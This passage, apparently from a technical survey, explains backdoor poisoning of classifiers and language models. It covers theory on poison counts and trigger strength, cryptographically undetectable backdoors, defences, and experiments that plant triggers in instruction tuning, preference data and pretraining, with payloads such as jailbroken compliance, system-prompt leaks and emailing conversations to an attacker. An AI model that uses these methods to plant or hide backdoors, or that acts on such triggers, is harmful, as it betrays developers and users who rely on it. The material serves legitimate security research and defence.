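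They also proved that spare capacity is necessary and sufficient for this kind of attack, counting only the sets of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce. For an attack to succeed, triggered inputs must have probability zero in ordinary data, because mislabeling them would otherwise lower clean accuracy. The model must also be able to give them the wrong label while staying correct on everything else. Together these conditions mean that the capacity is at least 1, so spare capacity is necessary.

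Some learning problems leave a model no spare capacity, such as when a linear classifier must be right everywhere on data that fill a solid region with no unused directions. A more flexible model may still have some. For example, suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label changes twice across that range, and the model's output can change up to ten times. The model can then be wrong at four or more isolated points, which random data will almost never hit.

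A language model almost certainly has spare capacity in roughly this sense, because real text uses only a tiny share of the possible token strings. The theorems apply less directly because they assume two labels and a learner that fits every training example, whereas pretraining doesn't usually fit its data that closely.

### How much poison is enough

Manoj and Blum also calculated a number of poisoned samples that is enough for an attack success rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$. For some constant $C$, it is

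$$m = \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, measures a model's flexibility as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so, as Manoj and Blum point out, the poisoned fraction can be vanishingly small as long as there are enough poisoned examples.

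The three-number example shows why. Suppose the learner keeps the first two weights and chooses only the third. To fit the poisoned samples, the third weight must be greater than the largest of their first numbers, ignoring signs. The trojan can then fail only on a triggered input whose first number is larger still. With 99 poisoned samples, a new input's first number has a 1% chance of being larger than all of theirs. The expected attack success rate is therefore at least 99%, however many clean examples there are.

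The formula requires more poisoned samples for larger models, because the VC dimension grows with the model. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, the VC dimension equals the number of inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $C = 1$, the formula gives about 150 poisoned samples for 3 inputs and about 60,000 for 3,000 inputs. A neural network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would seem to need billions of poisoned samples. But Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 to plant a trojan in a face-recognition network, so the formula must be very loose for real networks.

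The theorem gives a sufficient poison count, which may be larger than necessary. It therefore allows the count to stay constant as the data grow, but doesn't predict that it will stay constant as models grow. In the linear case, the dependence on model size seems to be an artefact of the proof. All the triggered inputs lie on a shifted copy of the data's $s$-dimensional subspace, and a linear classifier restricted to those inputs has a VC dimension of at most $s+1$, however large $d$ is. The same argument then gives a count that depends on the data's complexity, not the model's size. Nobody has shown that this carries over to deep networks, but it suggests that the formula's growth with model size should not be read as a prediction.

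### When the learner can notice

A learner can sometimes detect poisoned data if it knows how large the weights need to be to fit clean data. In the three-number example, suppose every training example must score at least 1 in the right direction, which the weights (1, 0, 0) achieve on the clean data. Now suppose the trigger adds only 0.5 to the third number. It must raise a score of −1 or lower to at least +1, an increase of at least 2, so the third weight must be at least 4. If the learner limits the overall size of the weights to 1, no classifier within that limit can fit both the clean and the poisoned data, and the remaining training errors are a warning that something is wrong. Manoj and Blum proved a general version for linear classifiers and triggers no longer than the margin.

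Manoj and Blum proved a similar result for adversarial training when the developer knows every change that the attacker might make and can search all of them. The poisoned samples pair the trigger with the wrong label, while adversarial training on the clean samples pairs it with the right one, so no classifier can fit both. With enough data, either the training loss stays high and the developer rejects the dataset, or the loss falls and the classifier resists every permitted trigger. They saw this pattern in a small experiment on handwritten digits but left open how well it holds for deep learning.

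"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" shows that, under certain assumptions, filtering poisoned samples out of a dataset is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists triggers. An algorithm for either task can be turned into one for the other, provided that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned. This would explain why so many defences work by filtering. The weakest assumption is that the developer knows the possible triggers. This may be reasonable for tiny pixel changes, but for text the set would have to include every phrase, topic and date that an attacker might choose.

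### Trigger strength and poison fraction

Manoj and Blum's trigger is either present or absent. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, let its strength vary and calculated how strong it has to be when the attacker controls only a small fraction of the data. Their training data form three clusters with the same normally distributed noise:

- ordinary examples of the source class, centred on $\mu$, with the label $+1$;
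- ordinary examples of the target class, centred on $-\mu$, with the label $-1$;
- poisoned examples, centred on $\mu + \alpha v$, with the label $-1$.

The attacker makes the poisoned cluster by taking a share $\pi$ of the source class, moving it a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction $v$, and changing its labels. The model is a linear classifier with one squared term added (a quadratic neuron),

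$$f(x) = c + w^\top x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,(u^\top x)^2,$$

which predicts the source class if $f(x)$ is positive. Seddik and Seddik fit $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ by least squares, and they compare two versions. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives a linear classifier, which stands for "lazy" training, where the internal features stay fixed. In the feature-learning version, $u$ points along the trigger. They set this direction by hand, but when they also trained $u$ by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger was between about 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum.

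Leaving out constants, the derivation goes as follows. In the linear model, the poisoned cluster gives $w$ a component of about $-\pi\alpha$ in the trigger direction. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so its score changes by about $-\pi\alpha^2$. To push the score below zero, the attacker has to keep $\pi\alpha^2$ above some threshold:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

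With feature learning, least squares gives the squared term a coefficient $\beta$ of about $-\pi\alpha^2$. A triggered input has $(u^\top x)^2 \approx \alpha^2$, so its score changes by about $-\pi\alpha^4$, and

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

If the fraction of training data that the attacker poisons becomes 100 times smaller, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning.

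Seddik and Seddik also give exact formulas. Let $S$ be the distance from each class's centre to the boundary, and measure both $S$ and $\alpha$ in standard deviations of the noise. For small $\pi$ and a trigger direction unrelated to the class difference, the attack success rate is approximately

$$\Phi\Big(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,r\Big), \qquad r_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\pi\alpha^2}{2+\pi\alpha^2}, \qquad r_{\text{feature}} = \frac{\pi\alpha^4}{4+\pi\alpha^4},$$

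where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $S = 1.5$, clean accuracy is about 93%, and the success rate can never exceed about 98.5%, however strong the trigger is. A success rate of 90% requires these trigger strengths:

| Share of source class poisoned | Linear model | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

The centres of the two classes are 3 standard deviations apart, so even the trigger of 18.8 moves an input about six times that distance. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either model. To first order, the poison lowers accuracy on one class by as much as it raises it on the other.

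The formulas also predict near-trigger accuracy. For the linear model in the top row of the table, a trigger at half its training strength produces half the change in score, and the attack still succeeds about 46% of the time. With feature learning, the same trigger produces a quarter of the change, and the success rate falls to about 21%. Feature learning therefore makes the trojan more sensitive to trigger strength. But the neuron squares its input, so a trigger pointing in the opposite direction works just as well, which makes the neuron a poor model of a trojan that responds to one exact phrase.

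### Whether feature learning explains constant poison counts

Seddik and Seddik's formulas don't support their description of the result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a trojan in a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grow. If the dataset grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays constant, the poisoned fraction falls by the same factor, and the trigger has to be 3.2 times stronger. An attacker who keeps using the same phrase has no obvious way to make it stronger.

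If the trigger's strength is fixed instead, $\pi\alpha^4$ stays above the threshold only if $\pi$ stays above a fixed value. For $S = 1.5$ and a trigger of strength 25, the attacker must poison 1% of the source class in the linear model and about 0.003% in the feature-learning model. Both are fixed fractions, so the attacker needs a hundred times as many poisoned samples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The theory assumes an infinite dataset, so the number of samples doesn't appear in it.

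The formulas contain a possible reason for constant counts that applies with or without feature learning. They measure a trigger's strength relative to the natural variation of the data along the trigger direction. If ordinary data hardly vary in that direction, a tiny absolute change counts as a very strong trigger, and a very small fraction of poisoned examples is enough. In the limit of no variation, the result agrees with Manoj and Blum's linear case, where the fraction didn't matter. A phrase that never appears in clean text is close to this limit, which fits the prediction from boundary tilting. If the phrase were common, the number of clean examples containing it would grow with the dataset, and the attacker would probably need more poisoned examples too. So the rarity of the trigger may explain constant counts better than feature learning does.

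The experiments also differ greatly from work on language models. Seddik and Seddik used synthetic data and three pairs of image classes, such as ships and birds. For the images, they estimated each pair's averages and covariance, then drew 10,000 artificial points from normal distributions with those values. The poison fractions ranged from 1% to 36%, far more than anyone could expect to control in a web-scale dataset. Within that range, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted −1/2 and −1/4. They also trained an ordinary network in both a lazy and a feature-learning regime, and it needed a weaker trigger in the feature-learning regime at every poison fraction.

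Some differences in the results are larger than the theory can easily explain. On handwritten digits, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, although the theory predicts almost no difference. The models must therefore have differed in some other way, which may account for part of the gap in attack success.

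### Triggers hidden by digital signatures

An attacker who controls the whole training process can hide a trigger much better than one who only adds training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, without any test by the bank revealing this.

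A simple version uses a checksum. The company divides the input's values into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. It then adds a small circuit to the network that checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, as the group's secret bit requires. If every group passes, the circuit determines the network's output. For $n = 128$, a given input passes by accident with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, but the company can make any input pass by changing at most 128 signs. But anyone who reads the circuit or sees enough triggered inputs can learn to use the trojan too.

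Digital signatures solve this problem. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the model's input as a message $m$, a bit $b$ and a possible signature $\sigma$. If $h$ is the honest model, the tampered one is

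$$\tilde h(m, b, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (m, b), \\ h(m, b, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To use the trojan, the company chooses the output it wants by setting $b$, signs the result with its secret key, and writes the signature into the insignificant parts of the input. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, so no efficient test based on inputs and outputs can tell the two models apart. Seeing triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones.

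This proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof doesn't cover a bank that inspects the network's weights, where the circuit for checking signatures might be visible. But even a bank that found the circuit could not work out a valid trigger.

The signature trojan also responds only to an exact trigger. The model treats an input with one wrong signature bit as an ordinary input, so its accuracy on near-triggers is essentially its normal accuracy. Trojans in neural networks therefore do not necessarily respond smoothly to partly matching triggers, although the linear theory of adversarial inputs predicts that they do. Goldwasser and colleagues build the circuit by hand, so it is less clear whether ordinary training on poisoned data could produce a trojan this exact.

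Their other construction is undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that takes cosines of many randomly weighted sums of the input and trains only the final layer. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random weights, which look like ordinary Gaussian noise but have a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the cosines by about half a cycle, which reverses their signs and flips the output.

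The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm, including a quantum one, can find approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a more common type of neuron, relies instead on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. These trojans are easy to copy, since subtracting the original input from its triggered version reveals the key. Training also leaves the random weights in these networks' hidden layers unchanged, unlike in a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

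*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines signatures with obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing the function it computes. The resulting trojan is undetectable and impossible to copy, even for someone who has the obfuscated network. But developers normally release language models as ordinary weights, so a buyer might well be suspicious of an obfuscated one.

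### Limits on certifying robustness

These trojans also limit what anyone can prove about adversarial robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produces a classifier $h$ with no adversarial examples, and an attacker uses an undetectable trojan to make a classifier $\tilde h$ in which every input has an adversarial example. An efficient and reliable test that certified $h$ as robust would have to reject $\tilde h$. The test would then distinguish the two classifiers, which contradicts the assumption that the trojan is undetectable, so no such test can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the argument holds for any robust training algorithm that has an undetectable trojan, including algorithms not yet invented.

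The argument applies to someone who receives a finished model from an untrusted source. A developer who trains a model honestly may still know from the training method that it is robust. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an outside trainer could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since they are all the attacker changes in the cosine construction.

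Only someone with the key can use the signature trojan, whereas anyone with enough skill can exploit a natural adversarial weakness. A planted trojan can also work with much smaller changes to the input. In $d$ dimensions, geometry guarantees that most inputs have some error within a distance of about $\sqrt d$, while the cosine construction needs a change of about $d^{\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$. For a million dimensions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these distances are about 1,000 and 4, ignoring constants. Removing natural adversarial examples would therefore not rule out a planted trojan.

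A defender can try to disable a trojan without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing, which replaces the model's output with an average over many copies of the input with random noise added. If two inputs are much closer together than the size of the noise, their averages are nearly equal, so a small trigger has little effect. The attacker can respond with a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the model less accurate. Smoothing therefore works only when the defender has a good upper limit on the trigger's size, and a word inserted into a prompt has no obvious size of this kind.

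Further training is not guaranteed to remove a trojan either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that computes exactly the same function, with one extra layer and a similar size, but whose gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent therefore leaves the network and any trojan in it unchanged. A developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so the result is more useful as evidence that no general guarantee exists than as a realistic method of attack.

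A trojan can also be useful to the model's owner. A company can plant secret triggers as a watermark and later use them to show that someone has copied its model. Głuch and colleagues proved that every classification task, as they define it, allows at least one of three things:

- a watermark of this kind that others cannot remove;
- a defence against adversarial inputs;
- a transferable attack, meaning inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every model that a defender with a given amount of computing power could train.

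Głuch and colleagues found that tasks with bounded VC dimension have a defence that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of those tasks also allow a watermark, so a trojan and a defence against adversarial inputs can coexist. The researchers also found that if an attacker can use $T$ units of computation, about $T^2$ is enough for the defender whenever a defence exists under their assumptions.

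Głuch and colleagues describe related work by Christiano and colleagues from 2024, in which the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary data instead of chosen by the attacker. Defences again exist when the VC dimension is bounded, but no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits in general, given certain cryptographic assumptions. Deep networks are probably too flexible for the results showing that defences exist to help much in practice, and Głuch and colleagues note that standard guarantees based on VC dimension are ineffective for such models.

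### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Even without cryptography, planted triggers pose a problem for defenders who have the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The altered photos were still correctly labelled "cat". Models trained on this dataset became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat.

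The same dataset could arise without tampering if the photographers just happened to like cats in hats. An algorithm given only the data must return the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm. To do better, it needs an assumption about what natural data look like or what attackers do.

Natural triggers of this kind exist. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers made models classify other animals and objects as deer. Like Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, these features predict the label in the training data, but an attacker can add them to any image.

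Khaddaj and colleagues then identified the assumptions behind existing defences, along with a way to get around each one:

| What the defence assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned samples form a separate group in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows about the defence can design samples that blend in |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as being small | A hat is large but looks natural |
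| Learning the poison makes the model no better on clean data | Poisoned samples with correct labels can be consistent with the clean data |
| Features that appear in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Rare features often matter too, so ignoring them lowers accuracy |

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength at $k$ is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the benefit of adding one more. A successful trojan's trigger must have high strength at some $k$, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger when $k = 0$ and responds reliably once the training set contains enough poisoned examples. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than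 the planted one, and a defender has no particular reason to remove one and keep the other.

Khaddaj and colleagues planted trojans in CIFAR-10 in eight different ways. For each, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data and estimated how each training example affected the others. In seven of the eight cases, a score based on the trigger's strength ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, it did so only 61% of the time, because the dataset contained so much poison that removing half of it made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99%.

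In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger, so the defence searches for groups of training examples that strongly support one another. Before the defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76% across eight cases. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, or 20% in the case that started at 61%, and trained again. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points.

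This is good evidence that the assumption holds for simple trojans in small image datasets. Applying it to language models would be much harder. Nobody can afford to train 100,000 of them, so a developer would need a far cheaper way to estimate a feature's strength. Text also contains many strong features that are harmless. For example, a French greeting can switch a model's reply from English to French, and a detector that looked only for strong features might flag the greeting before it found a planted phrase.

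## Experiments that plant triggers through training data

Most of the proofs concern simple classifiers, so they don't show how an ordinary training run responds to a few poisoned samples. Researchers have tested this by poisoning the data of real language models at each stage of training and measuring how often the payload appeared. The best-known experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are weak by current standards. Later experiments have succeeded with less conspicuous samples and triggers.

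### Instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested whether poisoned samples for a few tasks could affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. They fine-tuned models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half for classifying sentiment and half for detecting toxicity. The trigger was the name of a fictional spy. They added negative or toxic texts that mentioned the spy to five of the datasets and labelled these texts as positive or harmless.

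They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen other tasks and counted how often the model classified them as positive. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained with 100 poisoned samples (about 2% of the training data), made this error 92.8% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop. Other phrases also worked as triggers, including an insult about an actor, which the model learned to treat as praise.

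Wrong labels are easy to spot if anyone checks the data, so Wan and colleagues also tried poisoned samples with correct labels, using only positive texts that mentioned the spy. The error rate was then 55.6% with 100 samples and 77.6% with 400. A simple classifier shows why correct labels work less well. Suppose it multiplies the count $x_i$ of each word by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text is positive. When it trains on a text with the label "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

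$$-\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{\sum_i w_i x_i}},$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger appears. If the total is +2, the classifier already gives the text an 88% chance of being positive, and each mention of the trigger contributes only 0.12 to the size of the gradient. If the total is −2, each mention contributes 0.88. A mislabelled negative text therefore teaches the classifier about seven times as much about the trigger.

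Wan and colleagues used this reasoning to select their poisoned samples. Compared with choosing mislabelled texts at random, this method raised the success rate on toxicity tasks from 37.7% to 70.7% but lowered it on sentiment tasks from 83.8% to 69.2%. A linear approximation seems to capture only part of what a language model learns from poisoned data.

The model also learned the trojan more slowly than its normal tasks. After two passes through the data, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, while accuracy was just 4.5% below its level after ten passes. Stopping training early is therefore a partial defence, but a developer who doesn't suspect poisoning has little reason to accept the lower accuracy.

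In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger. They poisoned some of 756 training tasks with samples whose correct output was replaced by the trigger phrase, then tested the model on 119 new tasks. With 756 poisoned samples in only two tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a clean model. Spreading the same number of samples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. The model learned a general response to the trigger only after seeing it in varied contexts, which fits the prediction that a trigger is as exact as the training data requires.

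The planted payload was to repeat the phrase, but the poisoned model often produced only a character or two. Larger models were more vulnerable in the experiment where the payload was a positive label, but the largest model was the least vulnerable in the one where the payload was general failure.

By 2025, attackers no longer needed to include the harmful behaviour in the poisoned samples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired them with the one-word answer "Sure". They also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. With more than about 50 poisoned samples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters began almost every triggered answer with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they then complied with the request. Without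 the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

The models must have learned to give harmful answers before the poisoning, because the fine-tuning data contained none. The trojan only had to get them past the first word, "Sure", as many adversarial prompts do. GPT-3.5 learned to say "Sure" just as reliably but stopped after it, so this weakness depends on the model's earlier training.

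The threshold of about 50 samples hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. But Tan and colleagues added one refusal for every poisoned sample, so an attacker who had to supply both would need about 100 samples. When all the requests in the fine-tuning data were harmless, it took more than 150 poisoned samples to make the models output "Sure" reliably, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered requests.

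### Preference tuning

An attacker who poisons preference data has less control because the language model never trains directly on the attacker's answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. If $R(p, a)$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$ to prompt $p$, and $r$ is the trigger, the attacker wants

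$$R(p, a_{\text{safe}}) > R(p, a_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad R(p + r, a_{\text{safe}}) < R(p + r, a_{\text{harmful}}).$$

Poisoning the reward model was easy. A clean reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, its accuracy on triggered pairs fell to 42.5%. With 5% poison it fell to 28.2%. The model matched the annotators' choices on only about 74% of clean pairs, so a complete reversal would have given about 26%. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger did not fall.

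Getting the trojan from the reward model into the chat model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward model, then compared the models' answers to 224 prompts with and without the trigger. They scored the answers with a clean reward model, removing the trigger from its input so that it could not affect the scores. For both sizes, the trojan appeared reliably only when they had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100.

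Unlike instruction tuning, where the model imitates answers written by the attacker, preference tuning has the chat model generate its own answers. The reward model can therefore reinforce the payload only when the chat model happens to produce it. Suppose the chat model initially gives a harmful answer to 1% of triggered prompts. With 212 triggered prompts, a single pass through the data would produce about two harmful answers to reward. With 2,100, it would produce about 21, and each successful update would make further harmful answers more likely.

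The strength of the reward matters too. At low poison fractions, the reward model preferred harmful answers by only a small margin, which the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model could outweigh. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that preference tuning is robust to bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

More training or a narrower goal reduced the amount of poison needed. An attack with 3% poison succeeded after two passes through the data, or when the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, although the murder-only attack didn't generalise well to other harmful topics. Two passes at 3% expose the model to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, yet the resulting trojan was weaker. Rando and Tramèr took this as evidence that the fraction of poisoned data matters more than the absolute number of poisoned examples. But the second pass repeated the same prompts,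 so the comparison doesn't establish which matters more.

The 5% figure is best read as a historical result for one training set-up. It depends on the developer reusing the attacker's prompts when training the chat model and never checking the labels. Rando and Tramèr also found that fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without reinforcement learning, did not produce a trojan that worked on new harmful topics. Tan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce a general trojan with different samples. The poisoned models from 2023 later became the basis for a public contest to find their triggers.

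### Pretraining

A trojan planted in pretraining has to survive the training that follows. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this by training language models from scratch on poisoned data. Their models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The researchers then used instruction tuning and preference tuning on clean data to make the models helpful and safe.

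The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker wouldn't know how the developer would format conversations later, so they used the formats of five other models. The trojans therefore had to carry over to a format that the poisoned documents had never used. Three of the four payloads had a measurable effect after the later training:

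| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false claim | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

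The last payload is not a trojan, since it affects anyone who asks about the subject. The gibberish trojan was well hidden because, without the trigger, poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as clean ones. It also survived when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens, or about 1 million, but not reliably when they poisoned a tenth as many.

The reason the harmful-compliance trojan failed is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn it, and the triggered answers were often incoherent instead of harmful. Another possible reason is that safety training directly contradicted this payload. The researchers took the harmful requests for the poisoned documents from the same dataset they later used for safety training, so the models may have learned safe answers to some of the same requests. Nothing in the later training contradicted the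 gibberish payload in this way. The 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that trojans survived safety training, but it planted them by fine-tuning after pretraining.

An attacker could plausibly reach the larger of these poison fractions. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a snapshot that developers use for training. Zhang and colleagues drew their training set from data that was 4.3% Wikipedia, so this would poison nearly 0.3% of the total. But because they kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens, their experiment could not show whether success depends on the poison fraction or the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues separated the two in 2025, with attacks using as few as 250 documents. By October 2026, research had extended to payloads that are actions by an agent, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*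 (2026).

### Kinds of trigger

Rare strings are the simplest triggers, because the model learns almost no other associations with them from clean data. They are still a standard test. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) evaluated a defence against rare tokens, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure, and poisoned 10% of the examples outside the target class. Rare strings are easy for the attacker to control, but a filter for odd text may catch them.

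Ordinary words make less suspicious triggers. Tan and colleagues compared a common verb, a rare noun and a Chinese character, and found that the choice made almost no difference to the attack success rate. With fewer than 100 poisoned samples, though, the common verb made the model's behaviour less consistent when the trigger was absent. The common verb may have succeeded about as often as the others, despite appearing in normal examples in the clean data, because the trigger was always at the very end of the request, where even a common verb is unusual. The model could have learned the combination of word and position.

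A trigger can be a sentence structure rather than a particular word. The attacker uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite texts into a rare structure, such as a subordinate clause followed by a short main clause, while keeping their meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes this method and another that rewrites texts in the style of poetry or the Bible, with success rates above 90%. Neither method adds an odd word that a filter could remove. However, according to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), structure and style generally work less well as triggers than individual words.

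An attacker can also require several triggers at once. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that puts one key phrase in the instruction and another in the text the instruction applies to. The payload appears only when both are present, so an innocent user is much less likely to activate it, and a defender who finds only one of the phrases will see nothing unusual.

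When the trigger is a topic, by contrast, the attacker expects innocent users to supply it. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, wanted a model to answer questions about a chosen topic as if each one included a hidden instruction, such as to be negative. They wrote varied questions about the topic and had another model answer them with the hidden instruction included. They then removed the instruction and added the questions and answers to a training set of 52,000 examples.

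With 520 poisoned samples, negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, and those about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%. Negative answers about abortion rose less, from 10% to 32%. With only 52 samples, the rate for Biden still reached 40%. The model that wrote the poisoned answers reached only 44% on questions about Biden when it could see the instruction, so the trained model had learned nearly the whole effect, even though these rates look low for a trojan.

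The examples had to be about the topic. When Yan and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions, written with the same hidden instruction, only 10.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative. When the trigger is a topic, near-trigger accuracy means answering normally on related topics. Yan and colleagues wrote separate sets of questions to measure this.

Dates can serve as triggers much as topics do. A language model has no clock, so it can respond to a date only if the prompt states it or contains clues to it, such as recent events. A trojan with a date trigger can pass every test before release and affect all users later. Reese and colleagues also list abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as possible triggers, and conclude that traditional detection methods cannot handle them.

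### Input length as a trigger

All of these triggers depend on what the text says or how it is worded. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input instead. Most modern language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input in parallel, so they need extra information about each token's position to account for word order. This information also reveals how long the input is.

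In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models to sort news articles into four topics. They poisoned the training data by selecting articles that met a length condition and changing their labels to the attacker's chosen topic. The condition could be a minimum length, a range or an exact length. They did not pad or cut off articles to meet the condition, because the model might then have learned to recognise the padding or the abrupt ending.

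With 90 poisoned samples, the average attack success rate was 91.43%. A clean model already assigns 25% of the articles to the chosen topic, so the trojan changed roughly 89% of the remaining answers. When poisoned samples made up about 5% of the data, success was close to 100%. Four models from different developers, with 4 billion to 7 billion parameters, learned all three kinds of length condition with success rates above 96%.

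Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed in this experiment, but Wen and colleagues measured it only on inputs that did not meet the length condition. If the trigger is a minimum length, anyone who submits a long enough article will get the wrong answer, and a developer who tests the model on articles of all lengths should notice. An exact length is much harder to notice, but the attacker then has to know how the developer's software splits text into tokens.

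Wen and colleagues checked that the model really was responding to position. They took a model with a trigger of at least 90 tokens and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens, while changing the position numbers that it received:

- Adding 40 or 80 to every position number had no effect. The model chose the attacker's topic 24.2% of the time, as it did with the normal numbers.
- Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. Tripling makes even a 30-token text appear to span almost 90 positions.
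- Adding 50 blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect.

The words were the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the apparent distance between tokens, which was the trigger.

The trojan also worked with more harmful payloads. In one experiment, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions that a developer places before the user's message, once the input was long enough. It could do this with instructions it had never seen in training, including random strings, so it had learned to copy whatever was there. In another, the growing length of a conversation set off the trojan, and the model tried to email the conversation to the attacker. It did this in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens and 78% of those with at least 700, usually with the right text. The longest group had only 32 trials, and the researchers checked only the first 30 tokens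 of the copied text.

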